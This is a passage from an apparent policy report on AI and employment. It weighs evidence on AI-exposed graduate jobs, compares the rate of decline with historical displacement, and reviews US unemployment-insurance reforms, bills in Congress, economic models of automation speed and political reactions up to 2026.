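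The Census Bureau paper and Fairlie and Wu's results are harder to reconcile, because both measure graduate employment. They may differ partly because the Census Bureau paper singles out the most exposed majors, while Fairlie and Wu average over all majors. If a fifth of graduates had exposed majors and their employment fell by 5 points, average graduate employment would fall by 1 point, which a household survey with few recent graduates could easily miss.

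California's count misses almost everyone who was never hired, because people without a work history normally cannot claim unemployment insurance. The count is good evidence that mass layoffs had not begun, but it could be the same even if firms had stopped hiring graduates altogether.

The payroll study may also overstate the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys and that it shrinks when they account for education. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring are in the same direction but depend more on the exact method than they used to. The researchers describe their results as patterns and do not claim that AI caused them.

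### Interest rates and pandemic hiring

Technology companies and other office employers hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared and too soon for many firms to have reorganised around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also dates the decline to well before AI threatened widespread job losses. Output in these industries kept growing while employment fell, but companies can get more from fewer people without AI, especially after hiring too many.

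Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap among young workers remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they controlled for remote work and each kind of job's sensitivity to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so the later decline is more than the reversal of a hiring boom.

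However, some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones probably had other causes. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, argues similarly that the research on majors strengthens the case that AI is a cause but does not rule out the technology industry's hiring correction. The Economic Policy Institute is more doubtful, and its *Class of 2026* finds that AI exposure does not appear to be driving young graduates' difficulties.

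The evidence is fairly strong that occupations exposed to AI have become harder to enter, but only suggestive that AI has been one of the causes since about 2024.

### The yearly rate of decline

The table converts the figures for the most affected groups into the yearly rate used for earlier cases. The rates for women and men come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and the other two recent rates are calculated from the totals above.

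| Group | Period | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | 2022–26 | −3.2% |
| Women aged 22–25, most exposed fifth | 2022–26 | −4.5% |
| Men aged 22–25, most exposed fifth | 2022–26 | −2.5% |
| White-collar workers of all ages | 2023–26 | −0.6% |
| American factory workers | 2000–07 | −3.1% |
| Young telephone operators | 1930–40 | −8.9% |

Young people's jobs in exposed occupations have therefore been disappearing about as fast as American factory jobs did during the China shock. But the factory figure covers workers of all ages, many of whom lost their jobs when plants closed. About a quarter of people aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so employers can reduce the number of workers in this age group by 3% a year without dismissing anyone. In the payroll sample, total employment across all ages has grown since November 2022 at every level of exposure,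 though most slowly in the two most exposed fifths of occupations.

The figures for telephone operators are a closer match because they also cover only young workers. Young operators' jobs disappeared almost three times as fast. The number of older operators grew by nearly half in the same decade, and employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has also held up since 2022. But older operators in cities that switched to dial were, on average, worse off ten years later.

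### Capability, adoption and job loss

AI models are improving far faster than jobs are disappearing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

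The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do three days of work in any office job.

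By mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, 46% of American adults used language models at work, according to a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. AT&T took 21 years to convert 60% of its telephones to dial. But switching a city to dial removed most of its operators overnight, whereas someone who drafts one email with a chatbot counts as a user in the survey. Employers save labour only once they reorganise work around the software, and the share who have done so is much harder to measure.

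Job loss has not accelerated in the same way. The shortfall among young workers reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or 5.6 points a year. It then grew by 4 points in the next 11 months, a yearly pace of 4.4. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives yearly rates for the most and least exposed occupations:

| Workers aged 22–25 | Yearly change since November 2022 | Change in the past year |
|---|---|---|
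| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Young people's jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI disappeared slightly faster in the past year. But young people's employment in the least exposed occupations weakened much more, particularly for women, which suggests the job market is poor for young people in general. If AI is driving the decline, its effect on hiring is growing much more slowly than its abilities.

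Machines can normally do a job some time before they displace the workers who do it. Power looms matched the effective speed of a good handloom weaver by about 1820, but the number of weavers began to fall only after 1831. Cotton-picking machines went into commercial production in 1948 and took about twenty years to harvest nearly the whole crop. Both machines had to be cheap enough to compete with very low wages, and manufacturers had to build them by the thousand. AI doesn't need a new machine on each desk, so employers could adopt it much faster once they trust it with whole jobs.

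History is therefore most useful for judging how fast jobs are lost, because the same yearly rate can measure job loss in every case. It is a rougher guide to how fast AI is adopted, because earlier machines cost so much more to install. It offers almost no guide to how fast AI's capabilities improve, because a machine like the power loom improved much more slowly, taking 57 years to become about six times faster.

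## What support awaits workers displaced by AI

An American who lost a job to software in late 2026 could claim ordinary unemployment insurance and little else. Trade Adjustment Assistance never covered jobs lost to automation, and it stopped taking new workers in 2022. Congress has not replaced it.

### What a laid-off worker can claim

How much a claimant gets in unemployment benefits depends mainly on the state. Mississippi's average benefit was under $221 a week, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, while Massachusetts sets its weekly maximum above $1,000. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. In 2023 Florida and North Carolina paid for only 12, and 55% of claimants there ran out of benefits before they found work. The federal Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, can add 13 or 20 weeks, but only where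 unemployment is high. With the national rate at 4.0%, few if any states would qualify.

Only 28% of unemployed people in the United States received regular unemployment benefits in 2019, and Congress has not changed the rules that led to that figure.

Workers who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance too. Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to any long-term programme for the unemployed. Workers who keep their old employer's plan have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own.

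Unemployment benefits may also become harder to claim. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in November, would require claimants to complete at least five job-search activities a week and report them before receiving payment. The department wants to reduce differences between states. Someone whose occupation is shrinking could struggle to find five suitable vacancies a week, although contact with placement agencies and unions would also count.

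Denmark is much more generous than the United States. Its unemployment funds, most of them tied to trade unions, pay up to 90% of previous earnings for two years, with a ceiling of about 21,000 kroner a month in 2025 (roughly $3,000). Membership is voluntary, and workers normally need a year of membership and a minimum income before they can claim. Graduates who join within two weeks of finishing a course can claim a lower rate without having worked, though a 2023 reform cut the length of these benefits from two years to one. American graduates who have never worked normally cannot claim unemployment benefits.

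### The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act

On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democratic senators proposed a broad reform of American unemployment insurance. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents it as preparation for job losses to AI, but most of it would apply to anyone out of work.

The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) requires every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and sets a formula for the weekly amount:

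weekly benefit = the smaller of M and 0.75 × Q / 13

Q is the worker's earnings in their best recent quarter, which has 13 weeks. M is the state's maximum benefit, which must be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

Suppose the average wage is $1,200 a week and the state sets the maximum benefit, M, at the lowest level allowed, $800. A clerk who earned $900 a week would get $675, or 75% of their old pay. A programmer who earned $2,400 would get $800, or 33%. The ceiling applies to everyone earning more than 89% of the average wage, so many workers in well-paid occupations exposed to AI would get far less than 75%.

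Under a new bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, such as gig workers, and a Transition Wages programme for people displaced by AI. Blake also reports up to 26 extra weeks of support during retraining and, citing Roll Call, income support lasting up to two years.

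States would have until 1 January 2028 to meet the bill's new minimum standards for regular benefits. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day Wyden released it, some workers could have waited another 14 months for their states to meet the standards.

The proposal is unlikely to pass soon. It was still a draft in late October, and the Democrats had no Senate majority. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. When the Senate Finance Committee (2023) announced an earlier version, one supporter pointed out that bipartisan commissions had recommended such reforms in 1980 and 1996, which makes the enactment lag 46 years so far, counting from the first recommendation.

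### Bills to count job losses and test training

Most of the other bills are much smaller. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from a research centre on AI policy, reviews six that members introduced between March 2025 and March 2026:

- the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act
- the Economy of the Future Commission Act
- the AI Workforce Training Act
- the Workforce of the Future Act
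- the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act
- the AI Workforce PREPARE Act

The bills proposed in Congress would mainly pay for training, often through pilot schemes, and improve data on how AI affects work. The Clarity Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would make large companies and federal agencies report how many people they lay off, and how many vacancies they leave unfilled, because of AI. Counting vacancies matters because employers have so far cut hiring more than they have dismissed people. The Commission Act, from Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds, would set up a commission, as Congress did in 1964, to recommend ways of helping workers adapt.

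Better data would shorten the recognition lag but would not give displaced workers financial support. GovAI doubts that companies can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if jobs disappeared more quickly than in the past. None of the six measures appears to have become law. On 23 October 2026, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* still described Congress's measures as proposals.

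Two later Democratic bills would tax technology companies to help workers. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would put the money into a fund for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Representative Greg Casar's bill, described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. Wyden has also drafted a tax on data centres to fund help for workers.

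### Why an unemployment trigger would miss these workers

Extending unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% would help workers in a deep recession. Since 1948, the American rate has reached that level only in 1975, 1982–83, 2009–11 and 2020. It stayed at or below 7.5% in the 1950s, when coal mines cut most of their jobs, and at or below 6.3% between 2000 and 2007, when factories lost jobs to Chinese imports. With a national trigger at 8.5%, neither group of workers would have received 52 weeks of benefits.

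Triggers based on each state's own rate would have worked better for miners, whose job losses were concentrated in a few places. They would work less well for clerks, because every state has offices.

Large job losses confined to some occupations could leave national unemployment below the 8.5% trigger. In November 2026 about 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, a rate of 4.0%, which implies a labour force of about 172 million. Reaching 8.5% would take about 7.8 million more unemployed people. The Economic Security Project cites a Brookings estimate that 6.1 million clerical and administrative workers are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to find new jobs. If all of them lost their jobs at once and none found another, unemployment would rise to about 7.5%, a point below the trigger.

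A slower decline would be even harder to see. If a tenth of those workers lost their jobs in one year and were all still unemployed at the end of it, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.35 percentage points. Improvement elsewhere could easily hide that increase. The number of unemployed Americans fell by 900,000 in the year to November 2026, more than the 610,000 clerks in this example. The clerks' benefits would run out after 26 weeks, or 12 in some states, while the national figures still looked healthy.

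Young people who were never hired normally have no claim to unemployment benefits, so a longer maximum duration does not help them, whatever the unemployment rate. Many also barely affect that rate, because people who stay in education or give up looking for work do not count as unemployed.

The 2025 version of the reform, as summarised by Senator Bennet (2025), opened the jobseeker's allowance to people entering the labour force for the first time, and NELP expected it to help recent graduates. An earlier version set the rate at $250 a week, according to OnLabor. Some of the money would go to people who were about to find work anyway, though a payment that low gives them little reason to delay taking a job. The allowance would help graduates with rent, but they would still need an employer willing to hire a beginner.

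Triggers make sense for most unemployed people, who can find work quickly in a strong economy. Paying them for a year would cost more and might delay some of them in finding work. But this argument is much weaker for people whose occupation is disappearing. A better trigger for them might be the share of claimants in an occupation who run out of benefits before finding a job. It would respond slowly, because nobody runs out for several months, but it would not depend on the rest of the economy doing badly. The alternative is to have no trigger, as in Denmark, and accept the cost.

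Casar's bill has the same weakness. Its tax rate, and so its money for public jobs, would rise with unemployment.

### Should workers have to prove that AI took their job?

The Transition Wages programme is meant for people displaced by AI, so someone may have to decide which job losses AI caused. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers had to prove that imports caused their job losses, and at first none could.

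It would probably be harder to prove that AI caused a layoff than that imports did. Customs officials count imported furniture, but an insurer's new claims software leaves no public record. Employers hold most of the evidence, and some may blame AI for layoffs that resulted from bad decisions, because it makes them look modern. Others may deny using AI to cut jobs, especially if admitting it would cost them money. Under Casar's bill, for example, a company that runs an AI model with downloadable weights would pay the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

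The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for stronger support for people who lose a job, whatever the reason. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also recommends relying first on ordinary unemployment insurance, because it already covers workers in every industry.

GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* is more open to a special programme and recommends exploring a scalable form of "automation adjustment assistance". The best argument for one is that a bookkeeper with 20 years' experience may need two years of support, which would be very expensive to offer to everyone who is briefly out of work. But officials could identify such people without asking whether AI caused their layoff. They could offer longer support to anyone with many years in a job, or to anyone from an occupation that is shrinking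 in the official statistics. Some people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI would get help, but that seems a much smaller failure than TAA's.

### The competing designs and their costs

The costs below are simple multiplication and ignore administration, extra tax revenue and changes in behaviour. The weekly amounts and wages are assumptions, not figures from any bill, except that $250 was the allowance in an earlier version of Wyden's reform. The $10,000 figure was TAA's old limit on wage insurance.

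| Design | Could it help people never hired? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 26 more weeks of unemployment insurance at $500 a week | No | $13 billion per million people |
| Jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week for 26 weeks | Yes | $6.5 billion per million people |
| Wage insurance of up to $10,000 each | No | Up to $10 billion per million people |
| Public jobs at $45,000 a year | Yes | $45 billion a year per million people |
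| Cash payments of $1,000 a month to every adult | Yes | About $3.2 trillion a year for 270 million adults |

Wage insurance has the best evidence behind it, since the version for workers over 50 probably paid for itself. Officials need to know only the old wage and the new one, so nobody has to prove what caused the layoff. But it pays only people who find another job, so it would help least if AI removed many kinds of work at once. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes another form of insurance against disruption by AI.

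Hertel-Fernandez proposes that unions run both jobless benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. Denmark shows that such an arrangement can work. American unions would find it harder because they would have to build offices and payment systems in places where they have almost no members. In 2020, state agencies that already had such systems still paid millions of people late.

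A public job gives people experience as well as money, which especially helps those who have never been hired. Edwards suggests letting workers choose public employment instead of benefits, beginning with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. Public employment costs several times as much per person as benefits, and the government would have to find useful work for clerks and programmers where they live.

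Sperling (2026), an economic adviser to several Democratic presidents, also puts jobs first in *On AI*, with full employment as the goal. Sperling criticises universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, because its supporters in Silicon Valley presented it as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness. Newer proposals for an "AI dividend" would also pay everyone equally, whether or not they had lost a job. Nobody would need to check people's work history or why they lost a job, but a laid-off clerk would get the same as someone whose pay had just doubled. At the rate in the table, the yearly cost would be about three and a half times what unemployment benefits cost during the whole pandemic.

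These designs suit different degrees of job loss. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies besides unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of displacement is no reason to wait. That argument is most convincing for reforms that would be useful even if AI displaced few people, such as a 26-week minimum and a jobseeker's allowance, and less convincing for a $3 trillion cash programme.

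### Europe, Britain and China

Governments elsewhere have also done more to prepare for job losses than to insure people against them. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the EU's adjustment fund help workers whom a restructuring company was about to dismiss. The fund had previously helped people only after they lost their jobs.

In January 2026 the British government set up a unit to study AI and the future of work, and promised AI training for 10 million workers by 2030. In March 2025 it had proposed replacing its main contributory benefit for jobseekers, worth about £92 a week for six months, with a higher payment for a limited time. Its November 2025 budget funded six-month paid placements for people aged 18 to 21 who had been on benefits and looking for work for 18 months. The placements could reach young people who were never hired, but only after that wait.

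China's State Council told officials in August 2025 to assess the risks to employment as AI spread through the economy. That December the Beijing labour authorities publicised a case about a worker who collected map data until the company automated the job. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable change that lets an employer end a contract. Such rulings could make companies retrain or reassign existing workers, but a company can still avoid the problem by hiring fewer people.

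## What faster displacement could mean for political stability

No rich democracy has lost a large share of its jobs to machines within a few years, so nobody knows what that would do to its politics. Economists have modelled why a fast transition can do more harm than a slow one that removes the same number of jobs. Their models include government policies such as taxes but not elections or unrest, so any judgement about stability also depends on the historical cases and on how people are reacting to AI now.

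### Why speed itself can be costly

People do not easily change occupation mid-career. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses American census records of working men to compare two waves of technology: electricity and assembly lines after 1900, and computers after 1980. In the first wave, the occupations that benefited grew quickly, and older and younger men moved into them about equally. In the second, pay in the occupations that benefited rose quickly from 1980, but their relative employment grew only after 2000, and younger workers accounted for all the growth.

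Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. The new factory jobs needed skills similar to those that men in other jobs already had, but the jobs that grew with computers, such as scientist and manager, did not. When few existing workers can switch, the economy adjusts as one generation replaces another. If a working life lasts 40 years, newcomers replace only about 2.5% of the workforce each year. Adão and colleagues model who fills growing occupations, but their model suggests that many workers will struggle to move if their old occupations shrink much faster than that.

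Displaced workers also run short of money. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) model automation that lowers pay in one occupation. Workers there expect to earn more after they retrain and find other work, but they cannot borrow enough to cover the time in between. They cut their spending in the early years, when extra income would help them most. Firms decide how much to automate by discounting future profits at the market interest rate, which does not reflect this hardship. They therefore automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that does not care about inequality.

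In Beraja and Zorzi's model, fitted to American data, automation took 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy stretched this to 22 years with a tax on automation that began at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and fell to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated jobs gained the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lost 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. Overall welfare rose by only 0.20%. The argument for slowing automation also disappears if the government can get enough money to displaced workers in time. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements of about $20,000 for the average automated worker would help those workers as much as the tax, but would cost far more than Trade Adjustment Assistance ever did.

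Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, recommend a temporary tax on automation because displaced workers lose so much income at first. They estimate that only 2.7% of workers in automated routine jobs moved to other work each year, and only 1.8% of those in jobs facing Chinese imports. They calculate that the best policy would have been a 7.5–10% tax from 1985 to 1995, followed by a gradual reduction. They found no gain from slowing invention, because that directly reduces what the economy can produce, whereas a modest tax reduces output only slightly.

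The fourth model deals with crowding. In Levy Yeyati (2026), *Too Fast to Adjust*, a paper from Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If S is the share of jobs that machines eventually take and κ is the speed of adoption, then

peak yearly displacement = S × κ / 4

Suppose AI eventually takes over 20% of jobs. Displacement peaks at 1% of the workforce a year if κ is 0.2 and 2% if κ is 0.4, although the total is the same. Training courses and employers can absorb only so many people at a time. When workers are displaced faster than that, the queue grows, and some of them give up looking for work for good. Each firm ignores its contribution to the queue, so the market moves faster than is best for society. Better retraining raises the speed that is best for society, because more people can move through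 the system.

This result depends on the assumptions that people who give up never come back and that retraining works for those who get a place. Evaluations of American retraining have found mixed results. The basic version of the model also leaves out the higher wages that extra output could bring, and Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this overstates the case for intervention.

### An illustration with 10 million workers

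The layoff formula from the earlier invented example can show how the speed of displacement and the delay in policy together affect layoffs. Suppose AI threatens occupations with 10 million workers, roughly half the number in American office and administrative support. The table shows how many of these workers employers would lay off before new support arrived, assuming 4% left voluntarily each year. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast.

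| Yearly rate of decline | 1-year lag | 5-year lag | 11-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | 0.5 million | 2.1 million | 3.6 million |
| 20% | 1.6 million | 5.4 million | 7.3 million |

The number of young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI has been falling by about 3% a year. Jobs for handloom weavers, coal miners and nonwhite tenant farmers fell by about 9% a year for a decade or more. No large group in the historical cases had a sustained decline of 20% a year. Coal miners waited eleven years for the first law aimed at them.

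The 4% figure for attrition is a guess, but a reasonable one. Lehr and Restrepo's 2.7% covers people who move to other work, and retirement could add about 2.5%, for a total slightly above 5%. Using 5% instead of 4% would lower layoffs by a fifth in the 9% row but by only a sixteenth in the 20% row.

If employment falls 20% a year, nearly three-quarters of the layoffs over eleven years happen in the first five. If it falls 3% a year, nobody loses a job, but employers offer about 1.5 million fewer openings over five years than they would if employment were stable.

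Even the fast scenario could look mild in national statistics. If none of the 5.4 million people laid off over five years found other work, American unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 7.1%. That is below the 8.5% at which benefits would last a year under Senator Wyden's proposal. The calculation leaves out jobs lost in shops and restaurants where the displaced workers used to spend money, and any new jobs that AI creates.

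### The case for worry

When an occupation shrinks much faster than people leave it, employers have to dismiss workers in mid-career. English weavers and threshers in that position rioted, but most of them could not vote. Later, voting shifted in places that lost jobs to imports or robots, usually by a few percentage points or less. Larger shifts are more likely if displacement is faster and support comes late, but nobody has shown that they would grow in proportion to the job losses.

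AI could also affect many occupations at once. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators often became typists or secretaries instead. But the same AI model can answer customers, process insurance claims and write computer code, so a displaced clerk might find that the usual alternatives are shrinking too. Job loss on that scale would look more like the 1930s than the decline of one trade. Mass unemployment led to the Social Security Act in the United States and helped destroy a republic in Germany that many citizens had never accepted. Losses across many occupations therefore make major reform more likely, as well as breakdown where a political system already lacks legitimacy.

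A third worry is that governments collect much of their revenue from wages. American workers and employers together pay 15.3% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes. These taxes raise about $7,200 a year from a clerk earning $900 a week, and about $15 billion from 2.1 million such clerks. That is under 1% of the total they raise, so the federal government could cope with the losses in any row of the table. State unemployment funds are much weaker. After the recession of 2007–09, several states cut benefits because their funds had run out. If that happened again while AI was displacing people, voters could turn against whoever made the cuts, as some British voters apparently did after 2010.

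Workers might also have less power to win help. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would then want to tax them, because the elites feared revolution. Elites could calm a crisis with poor relief, but poor people knew that the relief might stop once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise of relief credible because poor people could defend it at elections. Earl Grey, the prime minister who passed the Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament that he wanted reform to prevent revolution.

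The shift towards reform in areas near the Swing riots fits this theory. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a different explanation in 2004, that many members of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to pay for public services rather than favours to a few.

Workers may also lose power when employers need them less, although this inference goes beyond Acemoglu and Robinson's argument. It is convincing for strikes, as the contrast between Pacific longshoremen and handloom weavers suggests. A strike by clerks would do an insurer little harm if software could do their work. The inference is much weaker for elections, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. In a democracy, losing bargaining power makes workers more likely to suffer the kind of neglect the weavers did. Where elections are not free, it makes repression more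 likely, because a government that no longer depends on workers' labour or taxes has less reason to listen to them.

### The case against

The first objection is that little displacement has happened and unemployment is low. If this continues, the main political effect will probably be frustration among young people who cannot find a first job. Some may vote differently or not at all, but that would be far from a political breakdown.

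Adoption may also stay slow even if AI keeps improving. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's capabilities to improve rapidly but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. The slow spread of power looms and dial telephones supports their argument, although AI needs much less new equipment in each workplace. Slow adoption would leave time for reform, but the farm workers waited decades without getting it.

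The workers most exposed to AI are better placed to defend themselves than weavers or sharecroppers were. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found in *The political geography of AI exposure* that exposure is highest among well-educated office workers in big cities. Of the 100 most exposed American counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. Arizona and Georgia, both swing states, are among the 15 most exposed states. Educated people vote more than others, so politicians have good reason to help them, much as British politicians took unemployment more seriously when it hit skilled workers with steady work records. This makes reform through elections more likely than riots. But clerical workers have less schooling and influence than software developers, and a law written for one group may not suit the other.

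Existing unemployment insurance also makes unrest like that of 1826 or 1830 unlikely, though it does not cover graduates who have never worked. The lags in the table apply only to the longer-term support that workers in disappearing occupations need.

The 1960s predictions of mass unemployment were wrong. Early alarm can still be useful, because Congress passed its retraining law before automation had put most factory workers at risk. If AI displaces few people, the most likely result is modest reform or none. But a false alarm now could make politicians slower to respond to a real one later.

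### Political signs in 2026

Public concern rose well ahead of measured job losses. On 30 March, Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Only 5% thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not, up from 37% a year earlier. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

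In a poll published on 8 October, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers from AI's effects (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so neither had yet won over the people who were worried.

On 3 November, 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were on the ballot in ten states, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after making data centres central to his campaign. But Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the local results to anger over utility bills and pollution. The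 results are therefore evidence of a backlash against the AI industry, but only weak evidence of a reaction to job loss.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. When speakers proposed a response to AI's effects on work, 55.2% of the proposals were for investment and adoption, 21.8% for regulation, 20.6% for training and only 2.3% for compensation. Radical-right parties, which gained votes from people exposed to earlier automation, also mostly supported adoption, but they could change position if job losses grew.

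Politicians may be cautious partly because speeches about AI do not mobilise people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Without any prompting, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a pessimistic political statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Optimistic and balanced statements made them about three points less willing. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only 3% did. People may respond differently once they know someone who has lost a job.

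Evidence on AI and voting is still limited and inconsistent. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, a study of 26 European countries, links exposure to AI with support for the radical right. Most of its survey data predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show a reaction to job losses from recent AI. In the United States, Muro and colleagues found that exposed places lean Democratic, but they attribute this to the kinds of people and jobs there. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that, until early 2026, the parties' supporters did not clearly differ in how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. A gap of 4.2 percentage points appeared at that point.

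Fear of job loss could weaken trust in democracy before many jobs disappear, and unemployment benefits would not reach worried people who still have their jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, by Armin Granulo and colleagues, draws on a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers controlled for political views and social background. In experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States, participants who read that AI replaces workers reported less trust in democracy than those who read that it creates jobs. The experiments measured immediate reactions to a short text, and those reactions may fade.

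Money may not fully make up for losing a job. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from the AI developer Google DeepMind. About a fifth of workers said they would keep their jobs even if offered 120% of their pay to stop. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status were more pessimistic about politics, and more inclined to call the system "rigged", than those who worked mainly for the money. The survey cannot show which belief came first, but it offers one explanation for why generous welfare states have not kept workers in routine jobs from voting for the radical right.
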